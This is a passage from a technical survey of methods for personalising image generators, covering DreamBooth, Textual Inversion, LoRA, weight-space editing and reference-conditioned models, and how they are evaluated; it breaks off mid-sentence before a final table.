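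Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization*, make the same criticism of DreamBooth itself. They argue that CLIP-I and DINO scores rise when a model reproduces the backgrounds, colours, lighting and poses of its training photographs, even if it can't put the subject anywhere new. They trained DreamBooth on nine subjects for 2,000 steps, twice as many as Ruiz and colleagues used. One subject, a cat, had the highest CLIP-I score of the nine (0.935) and the lowest CLIP-T score (0.192).

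They then weakened the identifier's influence on the prompt. The cat's CLIP-I fell to 0.870 and its CLIP-T rose to 0.234. Human raters' scores out of 10 rose from 5.0 to 7.5 for fit to the prompt but fell from 9.98 to 9.30 for the cat's identity, so some of the fall in CLIP-I reflected a real loss of likeness. The scores exaggerate how well an overfitted model does, but the subject in its pictures can still look right.

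Copying can also inflate CLIP-T a little. If the prompt is "a [V] cat next to a cabin", a picture of only the cat still matches part of it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed a second CLIP-T score with the subject left out of the text. Averaged over the nine subjects, DreamBooth scored 0.219 on the full prompt and 0.145 without the subject.

### Picking the subject out from lookalikes

Another weakness of similarity scores is that a generated zebra can score highly against your zebra simply because all zebras are similar. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) replaced the similarity score with a retrieval test, which measures whether the generated animal resembles the right individual more than it resembles others of its kind.

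The experiment used photographs of ten individuals from each of five species (cows, zebras, tigers, giraffes and leopards). Each method received reference photographs of one individual and generated pictures of it in new places and poses. The test then ranked a gallery of about 100 real photographs, roughly ten of each individual, by their similarity to the generated picture. None of the gallery photographs had served as references. If the method has preserved a zebra's stripes, the photographs of that zebra should rank highest.

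The score is mean average precision. At each position in the ranking where a correct photograph appears, you calculate the share of photographs up to and including that position that are correct, then average those shares. If there were only two correct photographs, in positions 1 and 4, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/4, and the average 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. For a gallery of this size, a random ranking would score about 0.14.

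The choice of encoder also matters here. With real photographs as the queries, CLIP scored 0.485 and DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, scored 0.516. MiewID, an encoder trained to recognise individual animals, scored 0.803, so Kilrain and colleagues relied on it for the animals. Cutting out the background barely changed MiewID's result.

The zebras show the problem most clearly. IP-Adapter-Plus had a CLIP-I of 0.936 for zebras, the highest of the seven methods in the test, but its retrieval score was 0.166, barely better than chance. It drew convincing zebras in the right pose, with the wrong stripes. DreamBooth had a lower CLIP-I, 0.882, and a much higher retrieval score, 0.406. Averaging the published figures over the five species gives the same pattern:

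| Method | CLIP-I | GPT-4o's likeness rating | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.925 | 0.889 | 0.803 |
| DreamBooth | 0.848 | 0.702 | 0.536 |
| FLUX Kontext | 0.776 | 0.617 | 0.441 |
| Emu2 | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.374 |
| IP-Adapter-Plus | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.352 |
| OminiControl | 0.787 | 0.579 | 0.195 |

DreamBooth is the only method in the table that trains on the subject. It has the best retrieval score, though real photographs score much higher. It may have had an advantage, since training can use all of a subject's five to ten reference photographs, while methods like IP-Adapter-Plus usually take just one. FLUX Kontext, an editing model that takes a picture and an instruction, did better than DreamBooth on cows and giraffes.

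When the test used bird species instead of individual animals, IP-Adapter-Plus outperformed DreamBooth, scoring 0.736 to 0.509 on wrens. Kilrain and colleagues suggest that such methods draw on what the model learned about bird species before personalisation. That knowledge helps the model depict a wren's species, but not the stripes of a particular zebra.

The retrieval test still rewards copying. Kilrain and colleagues point out that a method that pastes the subject straight from its reference photograph gets an almost perfect score, so they recommend reporting CLIP-T alongside the retrieval score.

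### Vision-language models as judges

Many recent benchmarks use a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images, to rate the results. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 0-to-4 scale and criteria as their annotators. GPT-4o's agreement with people on likeness was on average 83% as high as people's agreement with each other, compared with 51% for DINO and 61% for CLIP-I. Its agreement on fit to the prompt was 98% as high, compared with 61% for CLIP-T.

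Removing the explanation of the scoring criteria from GPT-4o's instructions lowered the agreement on likeness for all seven methods. Telling GPT-4o to ignore the background also lowered it slightly for six of the seven, although cutting the background out had helped the DINO score.

GPT-4o judges fine detail poorly. In the zebra test it gave IP-Adapter-Plus 0.952 for likeness, and across the five species it rated that method's pictures above real photographs of the same animals (0.913 against 0.889). Huang and colleagues suspect that such models miss small differences in texture, shades of colour and markings that people notice easily. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with people improved between two versions released a few months apart.

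Researchers have tried several ways to make these judges more reliable. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) instructs the model to score identity and fit to the prompt independently, so a perfect subject in the wrong scene gets a high mark for identity and a low mark for fit. *RefVNLI* (2025) uses a model trained specifically to judge both, instead of a general chatbot.

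Another option is to show the judge two pictures and ask which is better. Peng and colleagues decided against this because GPT-4o's answer depended on the order of the pictures, and because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of methods. *GenArena* (2026) still uses pairwise comparisons, and converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Its tasks include prompts with several reference pictures.

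Pictures with several subjects are harder to judge, because a picture can contain every subject and still give one the features of another. *MIBE* (2026) covers this case with six recent generators, including FLUX.2, GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana. Its evaluator is an open vision-language model trained on about 60,000 pairs of pictures that two Gemini models had labelled. People labelled 4,020 further pairs without knowing each other's answers. Where the people agreed, the evaluator picked the same winner 92.2% of the time, and 88.4% of the time for generators that were not in its training data. It also ranked the six generators in the same order as the people.

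The 92.2% figure excludes the pairs people disagreed on, which are presumably the hardest. The 80 reference pictures also came from an image generator, GPT-Image-1, so the test doesn't cover photographs of real pets and belongings, where a small marking can identify the subject.

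## Where the new subject is stored: a word, a few matrices or the whole network

DreamBooth changes every layer of the denoiser, so each subject needs its own copy of the network, about 3 GB for Stable Diffusion. Other methods keep most or all of the model fixed and store the subject in something much smaller, in one case a single word. Their results also give some idea of how much of the subject the model could already draw.

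### One new word

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) appeared in the same month as DreamBooth and introduced Textual Inversion. A text encoder begins by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector per token. Textual Inversion adds a row to this table for an invented word, written $S_*$, and trains only that row.

The new vector $v$ starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". Training lowers the usual denoising loss on the photographs, with neutral captions like "a photo of $S_*$", but it adjusts the vector and nothing else:

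$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \|_2^2 \,\right]$$

$y$ is the caption and $c(y)$ is its encoding, which changes with $v$. The formula gives the $v$ with the lowest average error. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 a word vector has 768 numbers, so the whole subject fits in about 3 KB. Gal and colleagues used an earlier model and kept all 1.4 billion of its weights frozen. They trained the word vector for 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two graphics processors.

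Because the model itself doesn't change, there is no language drift and no need for class pictures. But the vector can only steer the model towards pictures it can already make, which Ruiz and colleagues give as the method's main limitation.

Textual Inversion learns a new word without changing the network, so it is a rough test of what the model could draw before any fine-tuning. Gal and colleagues asked people to describe each subject well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30. The learned word gave a closer likeness than these descriptions did, for example in the colour pattern on a teapot. So the model could draw details that the descriptions didn't bring out. But the method can still miss precise shapes and capture only the general idea of an object. Its images scored the same for likeness as randomly chosen training photographs, though Gal and colleagues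 warn that the score comes from CLIP, which isn't very sensitive to shape.

"An Image is Worth One Word" also tested two or three vectors per subject, which left the likeness about the same but made the subject harder to put in new scenes. Vectors close to those of ordinary words generally followed prompts well but lost details of the subject, while vectors far from them kept more detail but followed prompts less well. Changing the learning rate moved the learned vector closer to or further from those of ordinary words.

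### DreamBooth against Textual Inversion

Ruiz and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion, using the settings Gal and colleagues published. The last two rows come from the user study described earlier.

| | DreamBooth | Textual Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.668 | 0.569 |
| CLIP-I | 0.803 | 0.780 |
| CLIP-T | 0.305 | 0.255 |
| Users' choice for the subject's identity | 68% | 22% |
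| Users' choice for following the prompt | 81% | 12% |

Users were undecided in the remaining 10% and 7% of cases. Textual Inversion follows prompts worse even though it leaves the model's knowledge of language intact. This is probably because a single vector has to account for everything the photographs have in common, including settings and poses, and then brings all of that into each new prompt.

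In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found that DreamBooth fits prompts better than Textual Inversion, but their result for likeness was different. On ten sets of pictures, DreamBooth scored 0.781 for fit to the prompt and Textual Inversion scored 0.670. For CLIP similarity to the photographs, DreamBooth scored 0.776 and Textual Inversion 0.827. Kumari and colleagues suspect that Textual Inversion overfits the photographs, which raises its likeness score. Both groups were testing rivals to their own method, but they agree about prompts.

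### A few matrices

Kumari and colleagues wanted to find out which parts of the model need to change. They fine-tuned the whole denoiser on pictures of moongates (circular garden gates) and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their original size. The weights in the cross-attention layers changed the most, although they make up only 5% of the total.

In each of these layers, only the key and value matrices receive the text. Their method, Custom Diffusion, trains those matrices and one new word vector, and freezes the rest. The layer sizes that Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, list for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show how much this saves. There are 16 cross-attention layers, five of width 320, five of width 640 and six of width 1,280, and each matrix has 768 times the layer's width in entries:

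$$2 \times 768 \times (5 \times 320 + 5 \times 640 + 6 \times 1280) = 19{,}169{,}280$$

At four bytes per number, this comes to 77 MB, close to the 75 MB that Kumari and colleagues report, compared with 3 GB for DreamBooth. They also report that their method took six minutes on two A100 processors, while DreamBooth took about an hour on four. Ruiz and colleagues needed only five minutes on one A100 for DreamBooth, so the time saving depends on the set-up.

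Custom Diffusion's pictures are about as good as DreamBooth's. People preferred them 57% of the time for likeness and 54% for fit to the prompt. On a larger set of 101 subjects, DreamBooth was slightly ahead on likeness (0.752 against 0.744) and slightly behind on fit to the prompt (0.752 against 0.760). Training the word vector also matters, because likeness fell from 0.774 to 0.733 when it was left at its starting value.

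For the class pictures, Kumari and colleagues used 200 real photographs from the web whose captions resembled the prompt. When they used generated pictures instead, the subject looked about the same, but the model's pictures of ordinary members of the class became less like real photographs. KID, which measures this difference (lower is better), rose from 21 to 35. Ulusan and Kiefer had the opposite experience with portraits. The KID comparison favours real class pictures, because the photographs used to compute it came from the same web collection.

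The clearest gain is with two subjects in one picture. When Kumari and colleagues trained DreamBooth on a cat and a wooden pot together, it left the cat out of three of the four sample pictures, while Custom Diffusion drew both. You can also train the two subjects separately and merge the results afterwards, by finding the matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_W \; \| W C_{\text{reg}}^{T} - W_0 C_{\text{reg}}^{T} \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad W C^{T} = V$$

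$W_0$ is the original matrix, $C_{\text{reg}}$ holds the text vectors of about 1,000 ordinary captions, $C$ holds the text vectors of captions that mention the new subjects, and $V$ holds the outputs of each subject's separately trained matrix for those captions. The merged matrix must give the same outputs as the separately trained matrices for the new subjects, while changing the outputs for ordinary captions as little as possible. An exact formula gives the solution, which takes about two seconds to compute.

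Custom Diffusion still failed on some pairs, such as a pet cat with a pet dog. The original model has the same trouble with cats and dogs, because its attention to the two words falls on overlapping parts of the picture.

### Low-rank updates

Kumari and colleagues noticed that the changes to their matrices were simpler than the size of the matrices suggests. Any matrix is a sum of basic patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A few patterns accounted for most of the change, so keeping only those gave nearly the same results with a fifth of the storage. Forcing the changes to be this simple during training worked less well.

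That idea was already in use for language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze each weight matrix $W_0$ and trained an update to it, which they stored as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

For example, if $B$ is the column $(2, 1)$ and $A$ is the row $(1, 0, 3)$, their product is the matrix with rows $(2, 0, 6)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$, so five stored numbers produce six entries. This saves only one number, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the matrix. The *rank* $r$ is the number of columns in $B$, which is also the number of rows in $A$. In this example it is 1.

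The key matrix in one of Stable Diffusion's narrower cross-attention layers turns a text vector of 768 numbers into a key of 320 numbers, so it has 768 × 320 = 245,760 entries. A rank-4 update needs 4 × 768 numbers for $A$ and 320 × 4 for $B$, a total of 4 × (768 + 320) = 4,352, or about one fifty-sixth as many. From rank 226 upward, the two thin matrices together hold more numbers than the original.

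A rank-4 update depends on only four directions in the input. $A$ measures how strongly the input points in each direction, and $B$ turns those four measurements into a change in the output. If an input is at right angles to all four directions, the update doesn't change the output, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, and at full rank, with LoRA on every matrix, the method can do roughly what ordinary fine-tuning can.

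Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the update $BA$ is zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, you can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its normal speed, then subtract it to switch to a different update. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a rank-4 update to the query and value matrices took up 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model.

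LoRA determines only which numbers are trained, so you can use it with DreamBooth's captions, identifier and class pictures. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Diffu-LoRA*, keep the whole DreamBooth loss, including the class term. They study how to divide a fixed total rank among the layers. People usually give every layer the same rank.

One method starts with more rank than it needs and attaches an adjustable weight, called a gate, to each column-and-row pattern. It trains the patterns on one part of the data and the gates on another, so a pattern that only memorises the training photographs shouldn't get a high gate. It then removes the patterns with the lowest gates, a few at a time, with more training in between. On Stable Diffusion this gave better overall results than both full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. A drawback is that it can't train the patterns on all the photographs, which matters when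 you only have four.

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, at four bytes per number, the storage for one subject compares like this:

| Method | What training changes | Numbers stored | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | one word vector | 768 | 3 KB |
| LoRA, rank 1 | updates to query and value matrices | 99,648 | 0.4 MB |
| LoRA, rank 16 | updates across the denoiser | about 6 million | 24 MB |
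| Custom Diffusion | key and value matrices in cross-attention, one word vector | about 19 million | 75 MB |
| DreamBooth | the whole denoiser | about 800 million | 3 GB |

LoRA stores fewer numbers than Custom Diffusion but can reach more of the network.

### What people use now

LoRA is the most widely used of the methods that train on the subject. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) reports that by May 2025 the sharing site Civitai held more than 225,000 small add-ons for image models, 97% of them LoRAs. Their ranks ranged from 2 to 384, with 16 and 32 the most common. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model, used for 31% of the LoRAs. In late 2026, Grävinghoff and colleagues called LoRA the default way to adapt large models to new identities and styles.

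Ease of sharing is probably a large part of the reason. A LoRA file contains only the update, so you can post it online and anyone with the same base model can use it.

Training on a new subject takes minutes, and several groups have tried to skip it with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork is trained once on many subjects and then predicts the weight update for a new one. HyperDreamBooth, from the group behind DreamBooth, takes about 20 seconds per subject and is 25 times faster than DreamBooth, according to *Position* (2026), a paper about generating model weights. *LoFA* (2025) predicts full LoRA weights in seconds, with results as good as or better than those of LoRAs trained separately for each case. *Finetuning-Free Personalization of Text to Image Generation via Hypernetworks* (2025) claims only that its hypernetwork beat other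 methods that skip fine-tuning, on DreamBooth's subjects and on faces of people and animals.

### A space of people

A hypernetwork can only work if the updates for different subjects have something in common. The most detailed study of what they share is *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced weights2weights and treated each personalised model as a single data point.

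The researchers began with photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "male" or "bald". An image generator made ten pictures of the same synthetic person from each photograph, and they trained a rank-1 LoRA on each set of ten using the DreamBooth loss. They repeated this about 65,000 times on one base model, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned for realistic portraits.

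Each LoRA has 99,648 numbers, and Grävinghoff and colleagues show where they come from. The denoiser has 16 attention blocks, and in each one the LoRA updates four matrices. If the block has width $C$, three of the matrices turn $C$ numbers into $C$ numbers, and a rank-1 update to each costs $2C$. The fourth turns a text vector of 768 numbers into $C$ numbers and costs $C + 768$. That makes $7C + 768$ per block, and with the widths given earlier the total is

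$$5 \times 3{,}008 + 5 \times 5{,}248 + 6 \times 9{,}728 = 99{,}648$$

(Dravid and colleagues mention only cross-attention, but this total also needs the self-attention layers, where locations in the picture exchange information with each other.)

Each model is now a point in a space with 99,648 dimensions. Most points in that space don't correspond to a person, since the same numbers could encode any change to the model. Dravid and colleagues guessed that the points that do are close to a much smaller flat region. They looked for it with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most after that, and so on. They kept the first 1,000 directions, or components. A model in the space is then

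$$\theta = \bar{\theta} + \sum_{k=1}^{1000} \beta_k w_k$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the average of all the models, $w_k$ is the $k$-th component and $\beta_k$ is how far to go along it. A list of 1,000 numbers now specifies a person, and three things become possible.

**Sampling.** You can make up a new person by drawing each $\beta_k$ at random from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the real models have along that component. The resulting model draws the same invented face across pictures. Dravid and colleagues compared these faces with the closest ones in the training set and found that they often shared a feature, such as the jawline or the shape of the eyes, but weren't copies.

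**Editing.** To add a beard, you use the CelebA labels to find the flat boundary that best separates the models of people with beards from the rest. Moving a model at right angles to this boundary gives a person with a beard:

$$\theta_{\text{edit}} = \theta + \alpha n$$

Here $n$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is how far to move. The edit applies to the person, so the beard appears in every picture the new model draws. You can also add several edits together with very little interference between them.

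With only 100 components, the direction for a goatee also changed skin colour, and with 10,000 it could change eye colour and clothes. In a small study with 25 users, people preferred these edits to adding the feature to the prompt 87% of the time, and to Concept Sliders, which trains a separate LoRA for each feature, 72% of the time.

**Fitting one photograph.** Ordinary fine-tuning does badly with a single photograph. Dravid and colleagues trained only the coefficients $\beta_k$ on it, so the result had to stay inside the space of people. They needed 10,000 components for this, because 1,000 didn't capture the person consistently and 20,000 overfitted the photograph. No class pictures were necessary. They tested the method on 100 real faces, using a face-recognition network to score the likeness:

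| Method | Numbers trained | Time | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth with rank-1 LoRA, several pictures | 99,648 | 220 seconds | 0.69 |
| DreamBooth with rank-1 LoRA, one picture | 99,648 | 200 seconds | 0.43 |
| weights2weights, one picture | 10,000 | 55 seconds | 0.64 |

The space supplies most of what a single photograph leaves out, such as how a face changes with angle and expression. The method turns a painting or cartoon into a realistic person with similar features, because the space contains only realistic people.

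### How far the space extends

The evidence for this space comes mostly from synthetic faces on one base model. Grävinghoff and colleagues count only 9,256 distinct people behind the 64,974 models, because CelebA has several photographs of many celebrities. Someone with features that are rare in CelebA comes out as the nearest person the space can represent. Features that tend to occur together, such as being male and having a beard, are hard to change separately, though Dravid and colleagues found that this became easier as they added more models.

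Adding the updates for two people from the space produces one person who is a blend of the two, because both updates use the same directions. Custom Diffusion, by contrast, can merge two subjects so that both appear in one picture. You can add a LoRA for a drawing style to a person's update if the LoRA's changes are nearly at right angles to the space.

Besides their work on faces, Dravid and colleagues built smaller spaces from 120 dog breeds and 197 types of car. They could make a golden retriever bigger or turn a van into a sports car, but they judged these results by eye. Each model represented a whole breed or type rather than one dog or car, so it is still unclear whether a similar space exists for individual pets and household objects.

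Grävinghoff and colleagues tested how easily a model leaves the space by adding random noise to the 99,648 numbers of a LoRA, measured relative to the spread of the whole collection. Most faces were still recognisable with noise at half that spread, but at three quarters most had turned into textures that weren't faces. Random noise mostly points away from the directions in which people differ, so this fits with the useful region being thin.

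They then trained a network to compress each LoRA into a smaller code and expand it again. When they added noise to the code instead, faces were still recognisable at three quarters of the spread but became distorted or different at the full spread. The codes tolerate more noise, but compressing and expanding a LoRA visibly changes the face even without noise. Edits such as making someone bald worked about equally well on the codes and on the raw weights.

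*ImageGem* (2025) took LoRAs that people had made for their own purposes, reduced them to rank 1 and built a space from them in the same way. It found directions in that space that match a particular user's taste. *Spanning the Visual Analogy Space with a Weight Basis of LoRAs* (Manor and colleagues, 2026) combines a set of LoRAs into a new one for each input, in a single pass through a network.

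Liu and colleagues' results on painting styles complicate the idea that the cross-attention layers are the natural place to store something new. For each of 140 artists, they trained 30 LoRAs of rank 16, each on 15 randomly chosen paintings. They then grouped the LoRAs by their weights alone and measured how well the groups matched the artists, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. Grouping by the weights of the feedforward layers, which process each location in the picture separately, scored 96.5%, compared with 94.8% for the self-attention layers and 67.3% for the cross-attention layers.

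Each of these LoRAs had its own random identifier, so the cross-attention layers had to learn a different word every time, and Liu and colleagues think this partly explains the low score. A style is also not the same as a subject. Custom Diffusion shows that cross-attention can hold a subject when nothing else can change, but when every layer can change, most of what separates one artist from another seems to end up elsewhere in the network.

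## Drawing a new subject from reference images without retraining

A hypernetwork cuts the work for a new subject to seconds, but it still produces a new set of weights for each one. *Reference-conditioned generation* uses the same weights for your dog, your neighbour's dog and the yellow clock. You supply the subject's photographs along with the prompt each time you want a picture, so the weights never have to store the details of your dog. This matters for what personalisation shows about generalisation.

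To draw a new subject without retraining, the network needs a general ability to take a thing's appearance from one picture and draw that thing in another. It learns this once, from a very large number of examples. Designs differ mainly in how they feed the photograph into the denoiser.

### A second cross-attention for pictures

Ye, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent published the best-known adapter of this kind, IP-Adapter, in 2023. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the photograph into one vector, and a small trained network expands it into four, each as long as a word vector. Every cross-attention layer then runs twice, once over the words and once over these four vectors, and adds the results:

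$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V + \mu\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_r^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_r$$

Both halves use the same queries $Q$, computed from the half-finished picture. The model's original matrices compute $K$ and $V$ from the prompt, while a new pair computes $K_r$ and $V_r$ from the photograph $r$. The number $\mu$ sets how strongly the photograph influences the result, and setting $\mu = 0$ gives the original model.

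To make IP-Adapter, Ye and colleagues froze Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained only the parts they added, which have about 22 million parameters. About 19 million of these are in new key and value matrices, which are the same size as the ones Custom Diffusion trains. Custom Diffusion has to retrain its matrices for each subject, whereas IP-Adapter's matrices were trained once, on about 10 million captioned pictures, and work for any photograph.

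IP-Adapter easily loses fine markings because it reduces the photograph to 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers, using CLIP, an encoder that learned from captions. A later version, IP-Adapter-Plus, uses CLIP's features for every patch of the photograph and passes on 16 vectors, but it still drew zebras with the wrong stripes in the retrieval test by Kilrain and colleagues. For faces, InstantID replaces CLIP with a face-recognition network, which learned to tell people apart.

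### Reference tokens beside the picture's own

The other route puts the reference picture's tokens in the same sequence as the new picture's, instead of passing the reference through a narrow channel. It suits diffusion transformers, the type of denoiser in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which cut the latent into small patches, treat each patch as a token, and run attention over picture and text tokens together. In FLUX.1, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. FLUX.1 Kontext (2025), from the German company Black Forest Labs, encodes the reference picture in the same way and adds its tokens to the sequence. A patch at row $h$ and column $w$ has position $(0, h, w)$ in the new picture and $(1, h, w)$ in the reference, so the model can tell the two pictures apart.

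The model then uses attention to bring details from the photograph into the new image. Suppose your dog has a white streak on its face. The location where the new dog's forehead is forming produces a query that matches the key of the reference token showing the forehead, wherever the forehead is in the photograph. If that token scores 10 and the other 8,191 picture tokens score 0, it gets about 73% of the weight, and the location receives mostly that token's value, which encodes the streak. This happens in every layer and at every denoising step, with all 4,096 patches of the photograph available.

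Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit (2025) encodes the photograph twice. The latent encoder captures its detailed appearance, and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, processes the photograph together with the instruction to capture its meaning.

Google's and OpenAI's current image models also accept reference pictures, but neither company has published how they work. In 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as part of the same model that reads text and pictures, which would put the reference pictures in the model's context, much as in FLUX.1 Kontext. OpenAI's later image models may well work the same way.

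### What the training examples have to contain

A reference model trains on a target picture $x$, its caption $c$ and a reference picture $r$. With the velocity $v = \epsilon - x$ from the first section, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\| v_\theta(z_t, t, c, r) - (\epsilon - x) \|_2^2\,\right]$$

What the model learns depends on how $r$ relates to $x$. If they are the same picture, the easiest way to lower the loss is to copy $r$, including its pose and background, and ignore the caption. Ye and colleagues trained IP-Adapter with each picture as its own reference, relying on the narrow channel to prevent exact copying. That choice probably helps explain why IP-Adapter-Plus scored so high on likeness and so low on prompt fidelity in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

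A model that receives every patch of the reference $r$ needs to be trained on pairs of different pictures of the same subject. It can then lower its error only by taking from $r$ what the two pictures share and taking the rest from the caption. DreamBooth can learn a sofa that appears in all the photographs as part of the dog. A reference model has been trained on so many pairs in which the animal stayed the same and the furniture changed that one photograph can be enough to separate the two.

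Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *CopyCat* (2026) that most reference models learn from synthetic pairs because real ones are expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues at Google used the older method to fine-tune a very large number of models, each on one subject, then trained a single model, SuTI (2023), to imitate them all.

According to Zheng and colleagues, synthetic pairs usually match in a subject's general appearance but not in its small details. If a dog's streak differs slightly between the two pictures, training rewards the model for drawing a streak that is only approximately right.

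### Scores against fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues ran several reference models on the DreamBooth test set. The table lists the models' scores beside those Ruiz and colleagues published for DreamBooth.

| Method | Trains on the subject? | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | yes | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| OminiControl | no | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.312 |
| OmniGen | no | 0.693 | 0.801 | 0.315 |
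| UNO | no | 0.754 | 0.837 | 0.302 |
| USO | no | 0.750 | 0.828 | 0.320 |

On these scores, a model that has never trained on the subject does at least as well as DreamBooth. But the comparison reflects progress in base models from 2022 to 2025 as much as the difference between methods, because UNO and USO build on FLUX, a much stronger model than early Stable Diffusion. Copying also raises the scores, and in the retrieval test by Kilrain and colleagues, DreamBooth beat both OminiControl and FLUX.1 Kontext.

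Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance*, scored both kinds of method themselves, on 39 subjects with 25 prompts each. DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a DINO score of 0.649 and a CLIP-T score of 0.300. A LoRA version of DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 had 0.625 and 0.309. MS-Diffusion, which uses an image encoder and runs on SDXL, was worse on likeness (DINO 0.591) but better at following prompts (CLIP-T 0.321). When they cropped the pictures to the subject before scoring likeness, MS-Diffusion scored about the same as the LoRA version (0.752 against 0.750), though DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 still scored higher, at 0.779. Much of the apparent gap in likeness may therefore have come from backgrounds. Here too the base models differ, so small gaps don't mean much.

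DreamBooth and reference models differ most clearly in time per subject. DreamBooth needs about five minutes of training, plus time to make the class pictures, while a reference model needs none. But a reference model takes longer to make each picture, because attention compares every token with every other. One full-size reference doubles the number of picture tokens and so quadruples the comparisons. If that added two seconds per picture, the five minutes saved on training would be used up after 150 pictures.

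### CopyCat: three seconds of training, once

With CopyCat, Zheng and colleagues wanted to recover the fine detail that models don't learn from synthetic pairs. They took a trained reference model such as UNO, which stores its ability to use references in a LoRA on top of FLUX, and added a second, smaller LoRA of rank 4. They trained the new LoRA for four steps on a single picture, which served as both reference and target, in about three seconds on one graphics processor. They then used the same adjusted model for every subject in their tests, so CopyCat doesn't need training on each new subject.

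| Model | DINO before | DINO after | CLIP-T before | CLIP-T after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.754 | 0.800 | 0.302 | 0.300 |
| UMO | 0.754 | 0.796 | 0.298 | 0.296 |
| USO | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.320 | 0.319 |

Faces also improved, although training did not single them out. On XVerseBench, a newer test set, UNO's score for human identity rose from 59.2 to 69.3 with one person in the picture and from 37.6 to 46.7 with several.

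It is odd that this works, since training a model to reproduce its own input would be expected to teach it to copy. The result seems to depend on the number of training steps. After four steps, the model had improved on subjects it had never seen, and the choice of picture made almost no difference. With up to ten, it began to overfit the details of the one picture. The reference and target also had to match exactly. Using a different photograph of the same subject, or the same photograph at another resolution, brought no noticeable gain.

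Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model could already carry over fine detail and that the adjustment brought this ability out. That seems right, since four steps on one picture can hardly have taught it much about dogs or faces. The adjusted model may instead just rely more on the reference, including its pose, which would also raise DINO. CLIP-T fell only slightly, which rules out wholesale copying, but a retrieval test on individual animals would be a better check.

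Zheng and colleagues also tested which part of the network should learn to use references. FLUX processes text and picture tokens through separate weights in its earlier layers and through shared weights later. Reference models usually have LoRAs trained on all of these weights. When Zheng and colleagues left the text weights unchanged, the DINO score rose from 0.656 to 0.703, with both versions trained on the same limited data.

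### Guiding the subject and the scene separately

Kim and colleagues kept some training on the subject but changed how the subject is added to the image. They began with Textual Inversion and measured how much of the cross-attention each word in a prompt received. Attention was spread fairly evenly when the prompt used an ordinary word such as "dog", but when the learned word replaced it, that word received a median of 86% of the total, and words such as "purple" and "forest" received almost none. Learning up to five words for the subject improved the likeness but made the model follow the prompt less closely, because the extra words received still more of the attention.

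Their remedy, Decoupled Guidance, never puts the subject and the scene in the same prompt. It trains the subject's word alone, with no other words around it, and describes the scene in ordinary words, as in "a dog in the snow". At each step the network makes three noise estimates: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with no prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{scene}}$ with the ordinary prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{subj}}$ with the learned word. The sampler combines them:

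$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s_{\text{scene}}(\epsilon_{\text{scene}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)(1 - m) + s_{\text{subj}}(\epsilon_{\text{subj}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)\,m$$

This is classifier-free guidance with two conditions. The mask $m$ is 1 where the subject is and 0 elsewhere, so the learned word can't add the background from the reference photos. The mask comes from the model's own attention, which is faster than outlining the subject with a separate program (4.5 seconds per picture instead of 21.2). You can change either strength, $s_{\text{scene}}$ or $s_{\text{subj}}$, for each picture without retraining.

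The method works alone, storing a few hundred kilobytes per subject, or as an addition to another method, which then contributes a fourth noise estimate. Alone on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 0.802 for DINO on the cropped subject and 0.303 for CLIP-T, slightly ahead of DreamBooth on both, with every weight of the model frozen. As an addition, it changed the scores like this:

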